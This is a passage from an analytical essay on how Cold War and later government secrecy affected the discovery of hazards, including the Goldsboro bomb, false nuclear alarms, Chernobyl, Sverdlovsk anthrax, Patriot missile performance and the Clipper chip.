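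By then specialists had known about the possibility for 15 years. Secrecy did not prevent them from identifying it, and a question from the military had prompted the first study. Outsiders knew much less. The National Security Archive noted in 2022 that the American debate was still little known, although writers had discussed the same issue in British weapons.

### The Goldsboro crash

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. Three of the eight crew died. One bomb fell freely and broke apart on impact. The breakup of the aircraft pulled the safety pins from the other bomb, whose parachute then opened. That bomb went through its normal arming sequence, except that one switch, controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe".

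Sandia recognised the danger quickly. One of its engineers joined the Air Force team that left for the site within hours, and Sandia's reports from February 1961 identify the switch as the reason the bomb did not detonate. The public learned this only decades later. In 2013 the *Guardian* published a 1969 memo on the crash, written by a Sandia safety official and obtained by Schlosser, and in 2021 the government released much fuller versions of the 1961 reports.

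Even Stevens could not write freely about Goldsboro. In 1997, while he was drafting his history, the Energy Department issued guidance that classified any detail about an accident that was not already in an official summary. He therefore left his comments on the recovered bomb parts out of the shorter version, though readers needed that evidence to judge how close the bomb had come to exploding. Schlosser considers Goldsboro the closest call he knows of, because stray electricity could have bypassed the bomb's switch and engineers later found defects in other switches of the same type.

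Secrecy did not delay the repair, however. Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bomb respond better to such a crash, and kits were on their way to the Air Force. After the crash, the Air Force took that type of bomb off deployment until it had installed the modification. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking whether the services installed safety modifications on time. The next routine safety review would have caught a missing modification, but that review was usually years away.

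Even engineers with full access to the designs could not calculate the odds of an accidental detonation. In the late 1960s Stevens's department tested a computer program that traced the ways an electrical system could fail. To spare a contractor the security procedures, the staff drew up a circuit for an imaginary electric stove, with switches much like those in early nuclear weapons. The program found far too many failure paths for anyone to examine. The engineers turned instead to designs whose behaviour in a fire would depend on simple, well-understood physical properties. Their experience supports Danzig's view that nobody can reliably estimate such risks, but it also shows that engineers can reduce them without being able to calculate them.

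### Known faults left in service

In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, signed a letter arguing that seven weapons carried by aircraft had safety problems and that the government should retire or modify them. To make the case, his colleagues displayed a board of weapon parts that they had burned and crushed. Stevens recalls that Pentagon officials reacted angrily because they took the briefing as a challenge to how they managed the stockpile. The government then mostly delayed retiring or modifying the weapons.

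The dispute over one warhead, the W69, lasted until 1990. It armed a short-range missile that B-52s carried while on alert, and Stevens describes senior officials evading questions about its safety. Peurifoy was able to explain the problems to Senator John Glenn only because Glenn happened to visit Sandia in April 1989. In May 1990, Energy Department officials told a Senate committee that all the weapons were now safe, but testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut that claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). The *Washington Post* also exposed the issue. By the end of the year, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had permanently banned loading the missile onto alert bombers in peacetime.

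By 1990, Sandia had been pressing such concerns for 16 years, so the hazard was already known. Secrecy made it easier for officials to put off a decision, since few outsiders knew enough to press them for one. Blair (2014), a former missile launch officer who reviewed *Command and Control*, quotes Schlosser's conclusion that suppressing the truth gave a small elite "largely unchecked power". The W69 case supports at least the narrower claim that exposure to Congress and the press got results when internal warnings had not.

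Also in 1990, a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell reviewed the safety of the whole stockpile for Congress. In *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, published by the House Armed Services Committee, the panel was concerned that serious issues known for at least a decade had gone unattended for years. It explained that Cold War programmes had put military requirements first, such as longer range and more explosive power for a given weight, and had funded new weapons ahead of improvements to old ones. The panel saw no technical reason to delay fitting existing weapons with modern safety features. It proposed "Red Teams" to challenge designs and procedures, with direct access to the secretaries of defence and energy. A classified section covers individual weapons, but the public part also discusses some of them, notably the new Trident II submarine missile. Its warheads lacked the type of explosive that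 is less likely to go off in an accident, and they sat close to a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate.

Officials sometimes acted on a warning without any public pressure. A safety review of the Polaris A-3, a submarine missile, showed that a knowledgeable crew member could launch it by tampering with the shielding around its launch circuits. Richard Shay, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, thought the Navy's proposed remedy was inadequate. Walske agreed, and the Navy had to make changes costing millions of dollars.

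In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near misses in American nuclear forces, the political scientist Scott Sagan examined why military organisations learn so little from such events. He tested normal accident theory against high reliability theory and found that normal accident theory, the more pessimistic of the two, explained the record better. Secrecy within and between organisations was one of several obstacles to learning. The causes of a near miss are also often unclear, investigators work among people who all want to avoid blame, and operators may not report their own mistakes.

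Declassification cannot reveal near misses that nobody recorded. Harold Agnew, a physicist who later directed Los Alamos, told Schlosser that at a NATO base in 1960 he saw handlers unloading an atomic bomb pull out its arming wires, which started its arming sequence. Crews seldom recorded such mistakes. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation suspects that many mishaps remain unknown because people wanted to avoid blame and protect their unit's reputation.

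One of Sagan's cases shows how an accident could have looked like an attack by another state. In 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American base at Thule, in Greenland. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near the base so that its crew could report whether the base had been attacked if contact with its missile-warning radar failed. Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had crashed onto the base, it could have cut off the radar and produced the same signs of attack that the crew was there to check.

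### False warnings and missing years

Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers*, describes an inadvertent nuclear war as one that begins when a state mistakes an event, such as an exercise or a malfunction, for a nuclear attack or a provocation. The United States had several false warnings in quick succession. In November 1979, data from an exercise made warning displays show a large Soviet missile attack. In June 1980, the displays showed random numbers of incoming missiles, and investigators traced the fault to a single computer chip, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Officers checked the raw sensor data and found that there had been no launch.

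The people handling these alarms knew about them despite the secrecy. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* quotes Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, who complained after the 1979 incident that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that officials were complacent about them. Outsiders are limited by a public record that covers only a few years.

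Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used that record to model the risk of such a war between the United States and Russia. They treated American warning procedures as having three levels. Officers hold a "missile display conference" to evaluate an unclear signal, a "threat assessment conference" if the signal looks serious, and a "missile attack conference" if the president may need to decide whether to retaliate. Their data appendix gives annual counts only for 1977 to 1983. Display conferences ranged from 43 to 255 a year, and each year had either zero or two threat assessment conferences. They knew of no American missile attack conference. They assumed the procedures had been in use for about 37 years, so the published counts cover less than a fifth of that period.

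The model treats false alarms as random events that arrive at some average rate, and uses a fault tree, a diagram of the steps by which an alarm could end in a launch. In outline:

annual rate of mistaken launches = annual rate of false alarms that reach a leader × chance that the leader launches

The authors estimated both terms separately for calm periods and for crises. For the chance of a launch, *p*, they began by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated this for each alarm that a leader had received without launching. After *n* such alarms, the probability density is:

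*f*(*p*) = (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*n*

The average value of *p* is then 1/(*n* + 2). For calm periods they had one case, so *n* = 1 and the average is one third. In that case, in 1995, Russian radars picked up a scientific rocket from Norway and, as the Arms Control Association recounts, President Boris Yeltsin activated his mobile nuclear command system. For crises they had no cases, so the average is one half. These figures are very high for a decision to start a nuclear war, mainly because there is so little data.

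Undisclosed alarms would affect both terms, as a much simpler calculation than theirs shows. If leaders received *n* false alarms over 37 years and never launched, the estimated annual rate is *n*/37 × 1/(*n* + 2). One alarm gives about 0.9 percent a year. If nine more were secret, the figure would be about 2.3 percent. Ten times as many alarms would raise the estimate only about two and a half times, because each alarm that ended safely is also evidence that leaders tend not to launch.

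The missing years matter more for crises than for calm periods, when the United States normally requires confirmation from a second type of sensor before treating a warning as reliable. The model is based on the assumption that officers in a crisis would treat even an unresolved display conference as a serious sign of attack. At the published rates, a 30-day crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 would include between about 4 and 21 display conferences. Officers would resolve most of them within minutes, but a leader who seemed to face missiles from a nearby submarine might have almost no time to wait. The published rates varied sixfold within seven years, so they are a poor guide to the next three decades, when both sensors and computers changed and the true rate could have been lower or higher.

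American declassification could fill only part of this gap. Barrett and colleagues had no comparable series for the Soviet Union or Russia, only isolated incidents. In one, in September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a small American missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, later said he had refused to pass the alert to Moscow because nobody would start a war with five missiles.

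### Able Archer 83

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its commanders practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet forces raised the readiness of some nuclear units during it. In 1984 American intelligence analysts concluded that Soviet leaders did not fear an imminent attack and that much of the alarm they expressed was propaganda.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers with access to secret intelligence, reviewed the episode and reported in February 1990. It criticised the analysts for being too confident and concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". The interagency panel that hears classification appeals released the review, with deletions, in October 2015, after years of requests from the National Security Archive.

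The delay had different causes before and after 1990. During the exercise, Soviet secrecy kept Western governments from knowing what Moscow believed, and the analysts' confidence in their interpretation then discouraged reexamination. After 1990, American classification kept the review from outside researchers for 25 years. Barrett and colleagues list late 1983 among the periods of heightened Soviet alert, but they published their model two years before they could have read the American government's assessment of that period.

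The argument continued after the release. The historian Simon Miles, for example, argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders had not feared an imminent attack during the exercise. Researchers still lack many of the Soviet military and intelligence files that could show what those leaders believed.

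## Did secrecy delay warnings about fallout, reactors, nerve agents and germs?

The Goldsboro bombs did not explode, so people living nearby were not harmed by not knowing how close the bombs had come to exploding. In other Cold War programmes, fallout, nerve agent, germs and reactor debris reached outsiders who did not know of the danger. Secrecy is to blame in such cases only if it kept information from someone who could have acted on it. The evidence on Dhahran did not show that it had.

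### Fallout from weapons tests

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its yield was 15 megatons, about two and a half times what the designers expected, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium in the bomb would behave. Radioactive debris fell on inhabited islands downwind and on the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat. Secrecy cannot explain the unexpected yield, since the designers had the fullest access to information about the bomb.

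Secrecy helps to explain why the Atomic Energy Commission waited until February 1955, eleven months after the test, to publish an account of how far dangerous fallout had spread. By then the boat had returned to Japan with 23 sick crew members and ash on its deck, and Japanese scientists had analysed the ash. It contained an isotope from which the physicist Joseph Rotblat worked out that the bomb drew much of its energy from a uranium casing. The commission therefore had a real weapons secret to protect, and the ash was evidence of both that secret and the hazard.

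Radioactive iodine took longer to get attention. Iodine-131 settles on pasture, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid, where a small child receives a larger dose than an adult. The isotope loses half its radioactivity every eight days, and American fallout research in the 1950s concentrated on longer-lived strontium-90. The danger in milk was public knowledge by October 1957, when a reactor fire at Windscale in England led British authorities to destroy milk from nearby farms.

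The Atomic Energy Commission did not publish a study by Harold Knapp, one of its scientists, until 1963, and some of his colleagues had opposed its release. Knapp estimated that children near the Nevada test site might have received much higher thyroid doses than the commission had assumed. Congress ordered a national estimate of thyroid doses in 1983, and the National Cancer Institute published one in 1997. Classification played no part in that 14-year delay, and the earlier delay probably had more to do with misplaced priorities and a wish to reassure the public than with classification. Arvin Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, a reference work for people who classify documents at the Energy Department, thinks unnecessary secrecy about fallout was probably a major reason the commission lost its credibility.

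### The health of weapons workers

The Energy Department and its predecessors made nuclear weapons and were responsible for protecting the more than half a million workers who did this work over almost 50 years. *A Critical Review of the Department of Energy's Epidemiologic Research*, a hostile assessment of their record, argues that scientists should have learned far more about radiation from so much experience. The agencies measured many workers' doses, but for the first two decades they began no study that could establish the effects on health, so that part of the delay came from their failure to investigate.

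Thomas Mancuso, an occupational health researcher on a government contract, led the first adequate study, which started in the mid-1960s. It found signs of excess risk for several types of cancer. Other scientists disputed the findings, and the government then denied Mancuso and his colleagues further access to the data. Outsiders could not settle the dispute because the agencies, citing national security, withheld the records from almost everyone who did not work for them or their contractors.

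An adversary might have inferred something about weapons production from doses sorted by building. It would have learned much less from each worker's age, total dose and cause of death, which are the data an epidemiologist mainly needs. Mancuso's team also had access to the records until it reported an unwelcome result. This looks more like an agency protecting itself than one protecting weapons secrets, though secrecy gave it the means to do so. The restrictions began to ease in 1986, about 20 years after the study started, under pressure from Congress, other government agencies and journalists.

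### Nerve agent in Skull Valley

In March 1968 a jet sprayed the nerve agent VX during a test at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. About 6,000 sheep then sickened or died in neighbouring Skull Valley. A senator's office disclosed the test about a week later, which gave local people good reason to suspect the cause. The Army paid compensation without accepting responsibility. In 1970 its own researchers concluded that nerve agent had killed the sheep, but the public did not learn of their report until the *Salt Lake Tribune* published its contents in 1998. The Army had declassified the report in 1978, so it was formally secret for only 8 of those 28 years.

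The geneticist and Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg criticized the secrecy in a statement apparently written for Senator Gaylord Nelson. He argued that the "security blanket" had prevented "critical forethought" about dangers to the public before the test, and then kept informed professionals from helping to protect people after the accident.

The argument is plausible. An outside engineer might have asked what would happen if a spray tank kept leaking as the aircraft climbed. Such a leak is one explanation for how the agent travelled so far. But Lederberg did not name anyone who had foreseen the accident and been shut out by the Army. The testers already knew that VX is lethal and that wind carries droplets.

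He worried more about germ weapons. He warned that a single inhaled particle could start an epidemic hundreds of miles away "whose original source might never be provable".

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

Eleven years after Skull Valley, people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax. For ten years, Soviet and Russian officials blamed diseased meat or other natural causes, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. American agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military microbiology site there. When Soviet physicians presented the meat explanation in the United States in 1988, several American scientists found it plausible but wanted more evidence. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, was able to take a team to the city in 1992.

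For *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues had to work without the hospital records, which local medical officials said the KGB had confiscated. They began with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families, and compared it with gravestones and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They also interviewed relatives and survivors to find out where the victims had been in early April 1979.

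The team then mapped the 66 patients whose home and workplace it knew. Sixty of them had lived, worked or trained in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from Compound 19. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

Five victims who lived and worked outside the strip helped to date the release. They had attended military reserve classes at a base inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. The first recorded illness began on 4 April, and according to airport weather records, the wind blew along the strip between those dates only on the Monday. Meselson and colleagues concluded that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped from Compound 19 that day. They could not determine what the compound's staff had been doing or what caused the leak.

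Doctors could have used this information at once. Health teams gave antibiotics to the households of known patients, and officials seized uninspected meat at checkpoints, but nobody told them to look for everyone who had been downwind on 2 April. Anthrax spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before they cause illness, and antibiotics taken during that time can prevent the disease. The study's case table lists 13 people who fell ill on or after 20 April and died, so a prompt warning might have saved some of them. This assumes somebody at the compound knew about the leak. Officials there later said they had been working on a vaccine and knew of no escape.

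Secrecy protected a military capability, but it also helped the Soviet Union avoid questions about whether it was breaking the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which it had joined. In May 1992, 13 years after the outbreak, a newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying that the KGB had admitted a military cause. Scientific proof took two more years.

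### From Leningrad to Chernobyl

The most detailed evidence on the effects that missing information can have comes from the Soviet RBMK reactor, the type that exploded at Chernobyl in Ukraine on 26 April 1986. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, is the main international inquiry. In it, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised their 1986 account and reprinted a 1991 report by a Soviet commission that examined what the operators had and had not known.

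An RBMK produces power through a chain reaction in which particles called neutrons split uranium atoms. The cooling water absorbs some of the neutrons. When it boils into steam it absorbs fewer, so in some conditions more steam leads to more power, which produces still more steam. Operators control the reaction with rods that absorb neutrons. At the time of the accident, most of these rods had a graphite section attached below the absorbing part. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up until the absorbing part arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to go in completely.

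The danger depended on the "operating reactivity margin", which is roughly the number of rods' worth of absorber left in the core. Calculations made after the accident showed that with a margin of about 30 rods, an emergency shutdown strongly suppressed the reaction. With 15 rods, the shutdown had only a weak effect for the first six seconds, and with 7 rods it strengthened the reaction for the first eight seconds.

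An accident at the Leningrad plant on 30 November 1975 had exposed some of these weaknesses. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reconstructs it mainly from memoirs. An operator disconnected the wrong turbine, and the reactor shut down automatically. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, then built up in the core. To overcome it and restart quickly, the crew broke the rules by withdrawing almost all the control rods. Only one part of the core came back to power, and it overheated. A fuel channel burst, and radioactive material spread over the surrounding region.

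Specialists understood that the design was partly to blame. A commission set up in 1976 discussed how to shut the reactor down faster, and the Kurchatov Institute, the project's scientific adviser, wanted an additional emergency system. RBMK plants got one only after Chernobyl. The official explanation for the Leningrad accident was a manufacturing defect in the fuel channel. According to the Soviet commission, nobody told the people running RBMK plants the real causes.

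One ministry kept the information from another. The extremely secretive Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was responsible for nuclear weapons, ran the Leningrad plant. The energy ministry ran Chernobyl, and Yusov and colleagues report that its representatives could not even read the investigation's papers. Some of Chernobyl's future operators were training at Leningrad that month, including Vitaly Borec, who recalls it in his memoir *Jak jsme připravovali výbuch Černobylu* (2005). Borec went to the control room the day after the accident but could not see the shift log, because the plant's director had forbidden staff to share such information with energy ministry employees.

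Borec later supervised shifts at Chernobyl. Of the people in these cases, he comes closest to the person the test requires, because he was going to run the same type of reactor, asked for the record, and was refused on grounds of secrecy. The evidence is his own recollection, published three decades later.

Chernobyl did receive a rule that came out of the accident. The revised regulations required operators to shut the reactor down if the margin fell below 15 rods. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff there and at other plants thought the rule was meant to help them control how power was distributed through the core. The Soviet commission agreed that staff did not know the margin also determined whether an emergency shutdown would work.

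Secrecy does not explain why a later warning went unheeded. In late 1983, engineers starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl discovered that lowering the control rods could briefly strengthen the reaction. The chief designer's organisation told every RBMK plant that it intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. It never imposed the limit, and the IAEA concluded that "apparently the matter was forgotten". Many people seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

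The security services also had warnings. The Soviet authorities classified information about a September 1982 accident at Chernobyl's first reactor, according to a note on a KGB document published by the Wilson Center (1982). A KGB report on a release that year described measures "to prevent panic and provocative rumors", according to Rappler's *Unsealed Soviet archives reveal cover-ups at Chernobyl plant before disaster* (2021). That motive is more political than military. In May 1983 a KGB officer, Samoylov (1983), named Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl as the most dangerous plants because their design made a protective containment shell practically impossible.

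On the night of the explosion, Chernobyl's operators were testing whether a turbine could keep the cooling pumps running as it slowed down. They had withdrawn too many control rods and were running the reactor at less than a third of the planned power. One of them pressed the emergency shutdown button, which lowered the rods back into the core. The IAEA is not certain what started the power surge that followed, but thinks the descending rods were probably a decisive factor.

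Better information might not have been enough. The crew had already run the reactor for more than six hours on 25 April with a margin of 15 rods or fewer, and the Soviet commission assumed that they knew they were breaking the rule. The equipment that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure, so the operators probably did not have one during the critical part of the test. But the commission also thought that the crew might not have taken the risk if they had understood it. Operators may break a rule more readily if they think it concerns power distribution than if they know it keeps the emergency button from making things worse.

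Other causes were at least as important as secrecy. Yusov and colleagues put most of the blame for the 1975 accident on pressure to meet electricity targets. The reactor's design violated Soviet safety standards, and until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator belonged to the ministry responsible for the design. The IAEA blames poor communication between organisations for the ignorance at Chernobyl about the Leningrad accident, and does not mention secrecy as the reason. The memoirs do, and they make it credible that secrecy was one of the causes.

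After the explosion, Soviet officials also withheld part of the explanation. According to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020), the head of the government's investigation told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, on 3 July 1986 that both the reactor's design and the staff were at fault. He also reported 1,042 emergency shutdowns of power units in five years, 381 of them at RBMK plants. Yet in August, Soviet experts at an international meeting in Vienna blamed the operators almost entirely and did not disclose the flaw in the rods. Analysts elsewhere found that the official account did not fully explain the surge, and some proposed the effect of the rods as the missing cause, which Soviet experts acknowledged in 1987.

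### The selection problem

| Case | Who lacked what | Length of the gap | What ended it | Other likely motives or causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo | The public did not know how far dangerous fallout could spread | 11 months | A contaminated boat, then an official statement | Fear of opposition to testing |
| Iodine-131 | Families near the Nevada site had no realistic dose estimates | About 12 years from the first Nevada tests | A study by a government scientist | Focus on strontium-90, wish to reassure |
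| Weapons workers | Outside scientists had no access to health records | About 20 years from the first adequate study | Investigations from 1986 | Agency's reputation and liability |
| Skull Valley | The public had not seen the Army's own finding | 28 years, 8 of them under classification | A newspaper report | Liability |
| Sverdlovsk | Doctors and residents did not know the source | 13 years to an admission, 15 to proof | Political change and a field study | Concealing a possible treaty violation |
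| Leningrad and Chernobyl | Operators did not know the real causes of the 1975 accident | More than 10 years | The 1986 explosion and later inquiries | Electricity targets, protecting the designers |

We know about these six cases because somebody eventually uncovered the harm, so we cannot tell from them how often secrecy does harm. Nobody has counted the secret programmes that hurt no outsiders, and any harms still hidden would make the true number of harmful cases higher. The two deadliest cases come from the Soviet Union, which had no free press or independent regulators, so it is hard to separate the effect of secrecy from that of the political system.

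### Laboratory accident reports

Estimating how often accidents happen requires a record that includes those that hurt nobody. American laboratories that work with dangerous germs have no complete record of this kind. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017), written by two risk analysts, explains how this gap limited one risk assessment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, had hired the two analysts' firm to assess experiments that can make viruses more dangerous. They found only one source of data on human error from biological laboratories, and had to borrow error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. As a result, they could say which experiments were riskier than others, but not how likely an accident was.

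The law accounts for part of this gap. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 exempts certain records about "select agents", the most dangerous germs and toxins, from the Freedom of Information Act. These records include the notices laboratories must file when such an agent escapes, and information that would identify which laboratory holds which agent. The purpose is reasonable, since a list of laboratories that store anthrax would help a thief. But the exemption also keeps outside researchers from connecting an accident with the laboratory where it happened and the precautions in use there.

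Whether the public learns of a laboratory accident can depend on which office holds the record. In 2011, a ferret infected with a version of the 1918 influenza virus bit a researcher in New York through two pairs of gloves. The laboratory sent the researcher home to quarantine for a week, and no illness followed. The laboratory reported the bite to the select agent authorities and, under separate rules on genetic research, to the NIH. The public learned of it 11 years later from The Intercept's *Accident With 1918 Pandemic Virus Raises Questions About Pathogen Research*, which drew on more than 5,500 pages of NIH documents obtained through public-access requests. The documents cover hundreds of accidents between 2004 and 2021.

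Secrecy law is one of several obstacles to reporting accidents, and it may not be the largest. Ritterson and Casagrande found that institutions held back from reporting because they feared bad publicity and because, without standard definitions, a laboratory that reported every mishap might look less safe than one that did not. They recommended a national database of accidents and near misses, similar to the one in aviation. Some accidents are reported too late. One researcher in St. Louis reported a needle injury only after falling ill with chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus.

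The government has since opened some records. In June 2025 the NIH began requiring institutions to post their biosafety committees' minutes online. Some had previously failed to produce them on request. An executive order of May 2025 called for a public source of information on the riskiest pathogen research, with an exception for national security. Neither measure could change the 2002 exemption, which only Congress can amend. The select agent programme also publishes annual totals of losses and releases without naming the laboratories, so outsiders can follow the number of reported accidents but cannot tell from the totals which precautions work.

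## What do outside experts and the public find that insiders miss?

People who want accident records opened usually assume that outsiders would do something useful with them. Outsiders may catch errors that insiders have missed or would rather not correct, and they may ask questions that no agency pays anyone to ask. Past cases can show whether they do. The public also has a moral claim to judge many secret programmes because it bears their risk. That claim holds even when the public knows less than officials do, and it would hold even if officials always turned out to be right.

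### The X-ray laser

In the 1980s the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, tried to develop a laser weapon powered by a nuclear explosion. According to Hecht's *The History of the X-ray Laser*, about 50 thin rods around one bomb would each point at a different enemy missile, and the explosion would make every rod emit an intense beam of X-rays. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped to found the laboratory, and his colleague Lowell Wood promoted the idea to the Reagan administration. Teller wanted it to be the centrepiece of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence programme known as "Star Wars".

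Roy Woodruff, who managed weapons design at Livermore, thought Teller and Wood were overselling the laser. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reconstructed the dispute in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988). In December 1983 Teller told the president's science adviser that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he wrote to Paul Nitze, an arms control negotiator, that a single module the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Woodruff drafted a correction each time. He judged the desk-sized weapon "not impossible, but very unlikely." The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send the letters, and he didn't. Woodruff later gave his views to both recipients in person, but he never reached the national security adviser, to whom Teller had also written, or the director of the CIA,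 whom Wood had briefed.

Because the test results were secret, no physicist outside the programme could check Teller's claims against them. The people Woodruff wrote to could read classified material, so his letters were stopped for other reasons. Batzel thought the science adviser would not misunderstand Teller, and he objected to Woodruff discussing budgets with Nitze. The dispute was also more complicated than one honest insider against two people overselling the work. GAO found that most of the statements Woodruff complained about resembled the laboratory's official ones, some of them his own, and that the laboratory's scientists disagreed about how accurate the disputed statements were.

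In 1985 Livermore scientists realised that an instrument had given inaccurate readings of the beam's power, and in July they gave SDI officials corrected results. The public learned of the problem from the press in November. Thirty members of Congress then asked the Pentagon to postpone the next test, Goldstone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *30 Members of Congress Urge Delay of ‘Star Wars’ Laser Test*. The Pentagon refused. In GAO's *SDI Program* (1986), auditors confirmed the inaccuracies but rejected the newspaper's description of them as a "design flaw" and saw no need for a delay. Their reasons for rejecting the description were classified. Goldstone went ahead on 28 December 1985 and showed, Hecht writes, that the beam was dimmer than the laboratory had thought. Underground tests continued until 1992 without producing a weapon.

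Insiders, not outsiders, discovered this error. The auditors interviewed every critic the newspaper had named and found that all of them took part in the programme or reviewed it. The press and Congress spread the insiders' warning, but it did not change the test schedule.

### Patriot's success rate

Outsiders did much better with the Patriot missile. Its timing error at Dhahran was only one of the questions about its performance in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army said in March 1991 that Patriot had succeeded against 96 percent of the Iraqi Scud missiles it engaged, then lowered the figure to 69 percent that May and to 59 percent in April 1992. In *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, a panel of physicists (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) examined the dispute using only unclassified material.

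The Army's evidence was secret and poor. Patriot units did not routinely run data recorders, apparently because of concern that the recorders might cause malfunctions. In Saudi Arabia, a single engineer inspected the sites of about a third of the engagements, days or weeks later, when people had often filled in the craters and removed the debris. The Army then counted a lack of ground damage as evidence of success. The office that managed Patriot scored the engagements, with technical support from Raytheon, which made the missile.

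Two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had another source. Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, analysed recordings that television crews had made of the engagements. A video camera takes a frame every thirtieth of a second, and in that time a Scud falling at two kilometres a second moves about 70 metres. The researchers found the first frame that showed a Patriot exploding. They measured the gap between the explosion and the Scud's warhead, using the distance the warhead moved between frames as their unit. If the gap is *N* units, then:

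true miss distance ≥ (*N* − 1) × distance the Scud travels between frames

They subtracted one unit because the Patriot could have exploded at any moment since the previous frame, when the warhead might have been one unit closer. They called an attempt a clear miss only if *N* was at least 3, which means a miss of at least 140 metres at high altitude and at least 66 metres lower down, where the air has slowed the Scud. A Patriot had to explode within about 5 to 10 metres of a warhead to destroy it.

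Patriot's defenders pointed out that crews usually fired several missiles at each Scud, so even a perfect defence would produce many misses on film. Sullivan and colleagues accepted this and so compared results for whole engagements. The Army's 59 percent success rate implied 26 successes and 18 failures in 44 engagements. The recordings covered 27 to 29 engagements, and the MIT researchers scored 26 to 28 of them as failures and found none in which a warhead was destroyed. Even if Patriot had succeeded in every unrecorded engagement, there would have been too many failures for the Army's figure to be right.

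The panel reviewed the method closely but did not measure the tapes itself. It could not compare the two sets of scores Scud by Scud, because the Army's individual scores were still classified. It recommended releasing those scores, and concluded that a weapon's programme office and manufacturer should not be the only ones to study how it performed. Raytheon engineer Robert Stein and his co-authors, Kantelis and Zimmerman, still rejected the criticism in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999).

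Other evidence mostly supported the critics. In September 1992 congressional auditors with access to the secret data found strong evidence that warheads had been destroyed in only about four engagements, or 9 percent. Israel's wartime defence minister and military chief later said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over their country. The Army's 59 percent was still the official figure when the physicists published in 1999. Nobody has established the true rate, and it may never be known because of the missing recordings.

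Theodore Postol, one of the MIT researchers, was an outsider to the Patriot programme, but he told Congress in *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War* (1992) that he had previously advised the head of the US Navy on weapons technology. Television crews had also recorded the Patriot in action better than the Army had, which gave him evidence that outsiders rarely have when a secret weapon fails.

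### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government proposed that telephones use an encryption chip called Clipper, designed by the National Security Agency (NSA). The government would split each chip's key between two agencies, and police with a warrant could obtain both parts and listen to calls. The chip's cipher, Skipjack, was secret, but five outside cryptographers reviewed it at the government's invitation and found no significant weakness.

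Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in a different part of the system in 1994. Each chip sent a 128-bit block of data that allowed police to recover the key for the call, and the receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a check. The check used a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from other data, so a random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Blaze programmed a computer to try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. The user could then encrypt messages with the government's cipher while the police received useless data.

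The attack was too slow for most telephone calls but practical for email. An NSA official replied that anyone who wanted to avoid surveillance would choose an easier way, which was probably true, since criminals could use other encryption software. But Blaze had shown that the system did not reliably do what its designers had promised. He could show this without knowing the secret cipher because he had a working device and could observe which blocks it accepted.

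Skipjack's later history is more favourable to the insiders. Within months of the NSA declassifying the cipher in 1998, academic cryptographers could break a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but not the full version. The agency had designed a sound cipher in secret, though with a smaller safety margin than outsiders might have wanted. By then the government had given up on Clipper, mainly because of objections to the surveillance and weak demand.

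### Nuclear winter

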